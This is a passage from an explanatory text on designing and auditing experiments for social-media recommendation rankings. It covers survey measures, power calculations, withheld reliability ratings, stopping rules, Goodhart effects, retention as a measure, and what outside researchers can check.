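The platform first chooses one primary measure and writes it down. After six months, it will ask people whether their time on the platform over the past month was well spent, and compare the answers under weight 1 with those under the old ranking. It decides the smallest improvement worth having is 0.02 standard deviations. Detecting an improvement that small takes about 39,200 answers per group, so if one person in ten responds, the platform has to ask nearly everyone in both groups. It emails the question so that people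 who have stopped using the platform can answer too.

Next, the platform keeps ratings of one criterion, reliability, out of the ranking system and its training data so that they can serve as a check. Trained raters judge the reliability of a random sample of the videos each group watched, without knowing which group a video came from. If 5% of the videos watched under the old ranking are unreliable, detecting a rise to 6% under the new one takes about 8,200 ratings per group.

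A withheld criterion stops being independent if engineers keep choosing whichever version scores best on it. Among 20 equally good versions, the highest-scoring one will look almost two standard errors better than average by luck. The platform should therefore use the criterion to approve or reject a finished design, and collect new ratings for the next one.

The platform also names a few subgroups in advance, such as teenagers, new users and the 5% of people who watch the most unreliable videos. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, a 1% change for everyone may be a 10% change for a tenth of users. In this test, an average gain of 0.02 could be a gain of 0.2 for 10% of people and nothing for the rest. About 3,900 answers would come from that 10%, more than enough to detect a gain of that size. But if the platform looked at 20 subgroups with no real effects, it would have a 64% chance of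 finding at least one "significant" result, so it needs a stricter significance threshold for each subgroup.

The stopping rule has to treat harm and lost viewing differently. The platform stops the test early if there is very strong evidence (*p* below 0.001, say) that unreliable videos or reports of abuse have increased. It doesn't stop in the first three months just because watch time has dipped by 0.5%, since that rule would have ended YouTube's demotion of "trashy" videos. It also doesn't declare success early, because checking ten times at the 5% level and stopping at the first significant result raises the chance of a false positive to about 19%.

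Testing several weights helps to show whether the platform is over-optimising the survey signal. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented).

| Weight on the prediction | "Yes" answers to the trained question | Time "well spent", change in standard deviations | Unreliable videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 0 | 5.0% |
| 0.5 | 60.8% | +0.02 | 4.2% |
| 1 | 61.4% | +0.03 | 4.0% |
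| 2 | 61.8% | +0.01 | 5.5% |

The highest weight does best on the trained question. The other two measures improve up to a weight of 1 and then get worse, as Goodhart's law predicts. The platform should choose a weight of about 1 and keep the old ranking for a small holdout, because creators may take longer than a year to adapt.

The platform should also keep checking the model's predictions against new answers. In the Retentive Relevance system, about 80% of the videos above the upper limit were supposed to get positive answers. If only 70% did six months after launch, the ranking would be selecting more of the model's errors than before, and the platform would need to retrain the model or reduce its influence.

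### The objection that retention is a commercial measure

The plan above doesn't use retention as its primary measure, though many platforms would. Returning users see more advertisements, so a critic can say that a retention test only shows whether the new ranking is good for business.

Jonathan Stray argues in the interview with Hendrix that someone who keeps returning to a product for months or years is probably getting something out of it. This is a reasonable argument against relying on clicks, because people may click on a disappointing video but are less likely to keep coming back for a year if the videos disappoint them. It is a weaker argument that the product benefits them, since people also return out of habit, because their friends are there, or because they got a notification. Counting visits also doesn't measure harm to people who aren't users.

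In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, time spent on X rose while people's reported experience across the three platforms got slightly worse. This result concerns time spent, not retention, but it shows that use and experience can move in opposite directions.

Retention is still worth measuring, because a ranking that people abandon can't help them and a company is unlikely to keep one that loses users. The platform could decide in advance how many users it is willing to lose, and judge success by something else. It could, for example, let people try each ranking for a month, in random order and without labels, and then ask which they want to keep. They may still choose the more habit-forming one, so the withheld criterion remains necessary.

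### What outsiders can check

Browser extensions let outsiders test a ranking on real feeds, but only with the posts they can get. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a practical guide to these experiments, notes that researchers have less and less access to the full set of posts a platform could have shown. Stray and colleagues worked with the top 30 to 50 items that each platform sent to the browser. If a platform had already filtered out a good post, their software could restore it only by finding it elsewhere.

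Cost is another limit. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024), the call for entries to the experiment, put the cost of recruiting and paying participants at about $50,000 per ranking. A university could afford that, but many volunteer projects could not. Tournesol could instead use its own extension to show the recommendation box to a random half of the users who agree to take part. Even if all 1,707 of its Firefox users took part, a single survey at the end could reliably detect only effects of about 0.14 standard deviations or more. Such a test might show whether people watch more of the recommended videos, but probably not whether they are better informed or happier.

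Outsiders can also repeat Milli and colleagues' survey before and after a platform announces a change, asking people about posts from their own feeds. This would show whether the feed had moved closer to what people say they want, but not whether the change caused this. Regular public surveys have the same limit. The University of Southern California's Neely Center runs one on people's experiences with social media, and Cunningham and colleagues say it has reproduced many of the platforms' internal findings.

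Only the platform can confirm a claim about long-term retention, because only it knows who was in the holdout and who came back. It could make the claim much easier to check by publishing the primary measure before the test starts. After the test, it could publish the size of each group, the length of the test and every result with its margin of error. None of this requires releasing personal data. An outside auditor with access to the logs could then confirm that the platform had reported the test it announced.
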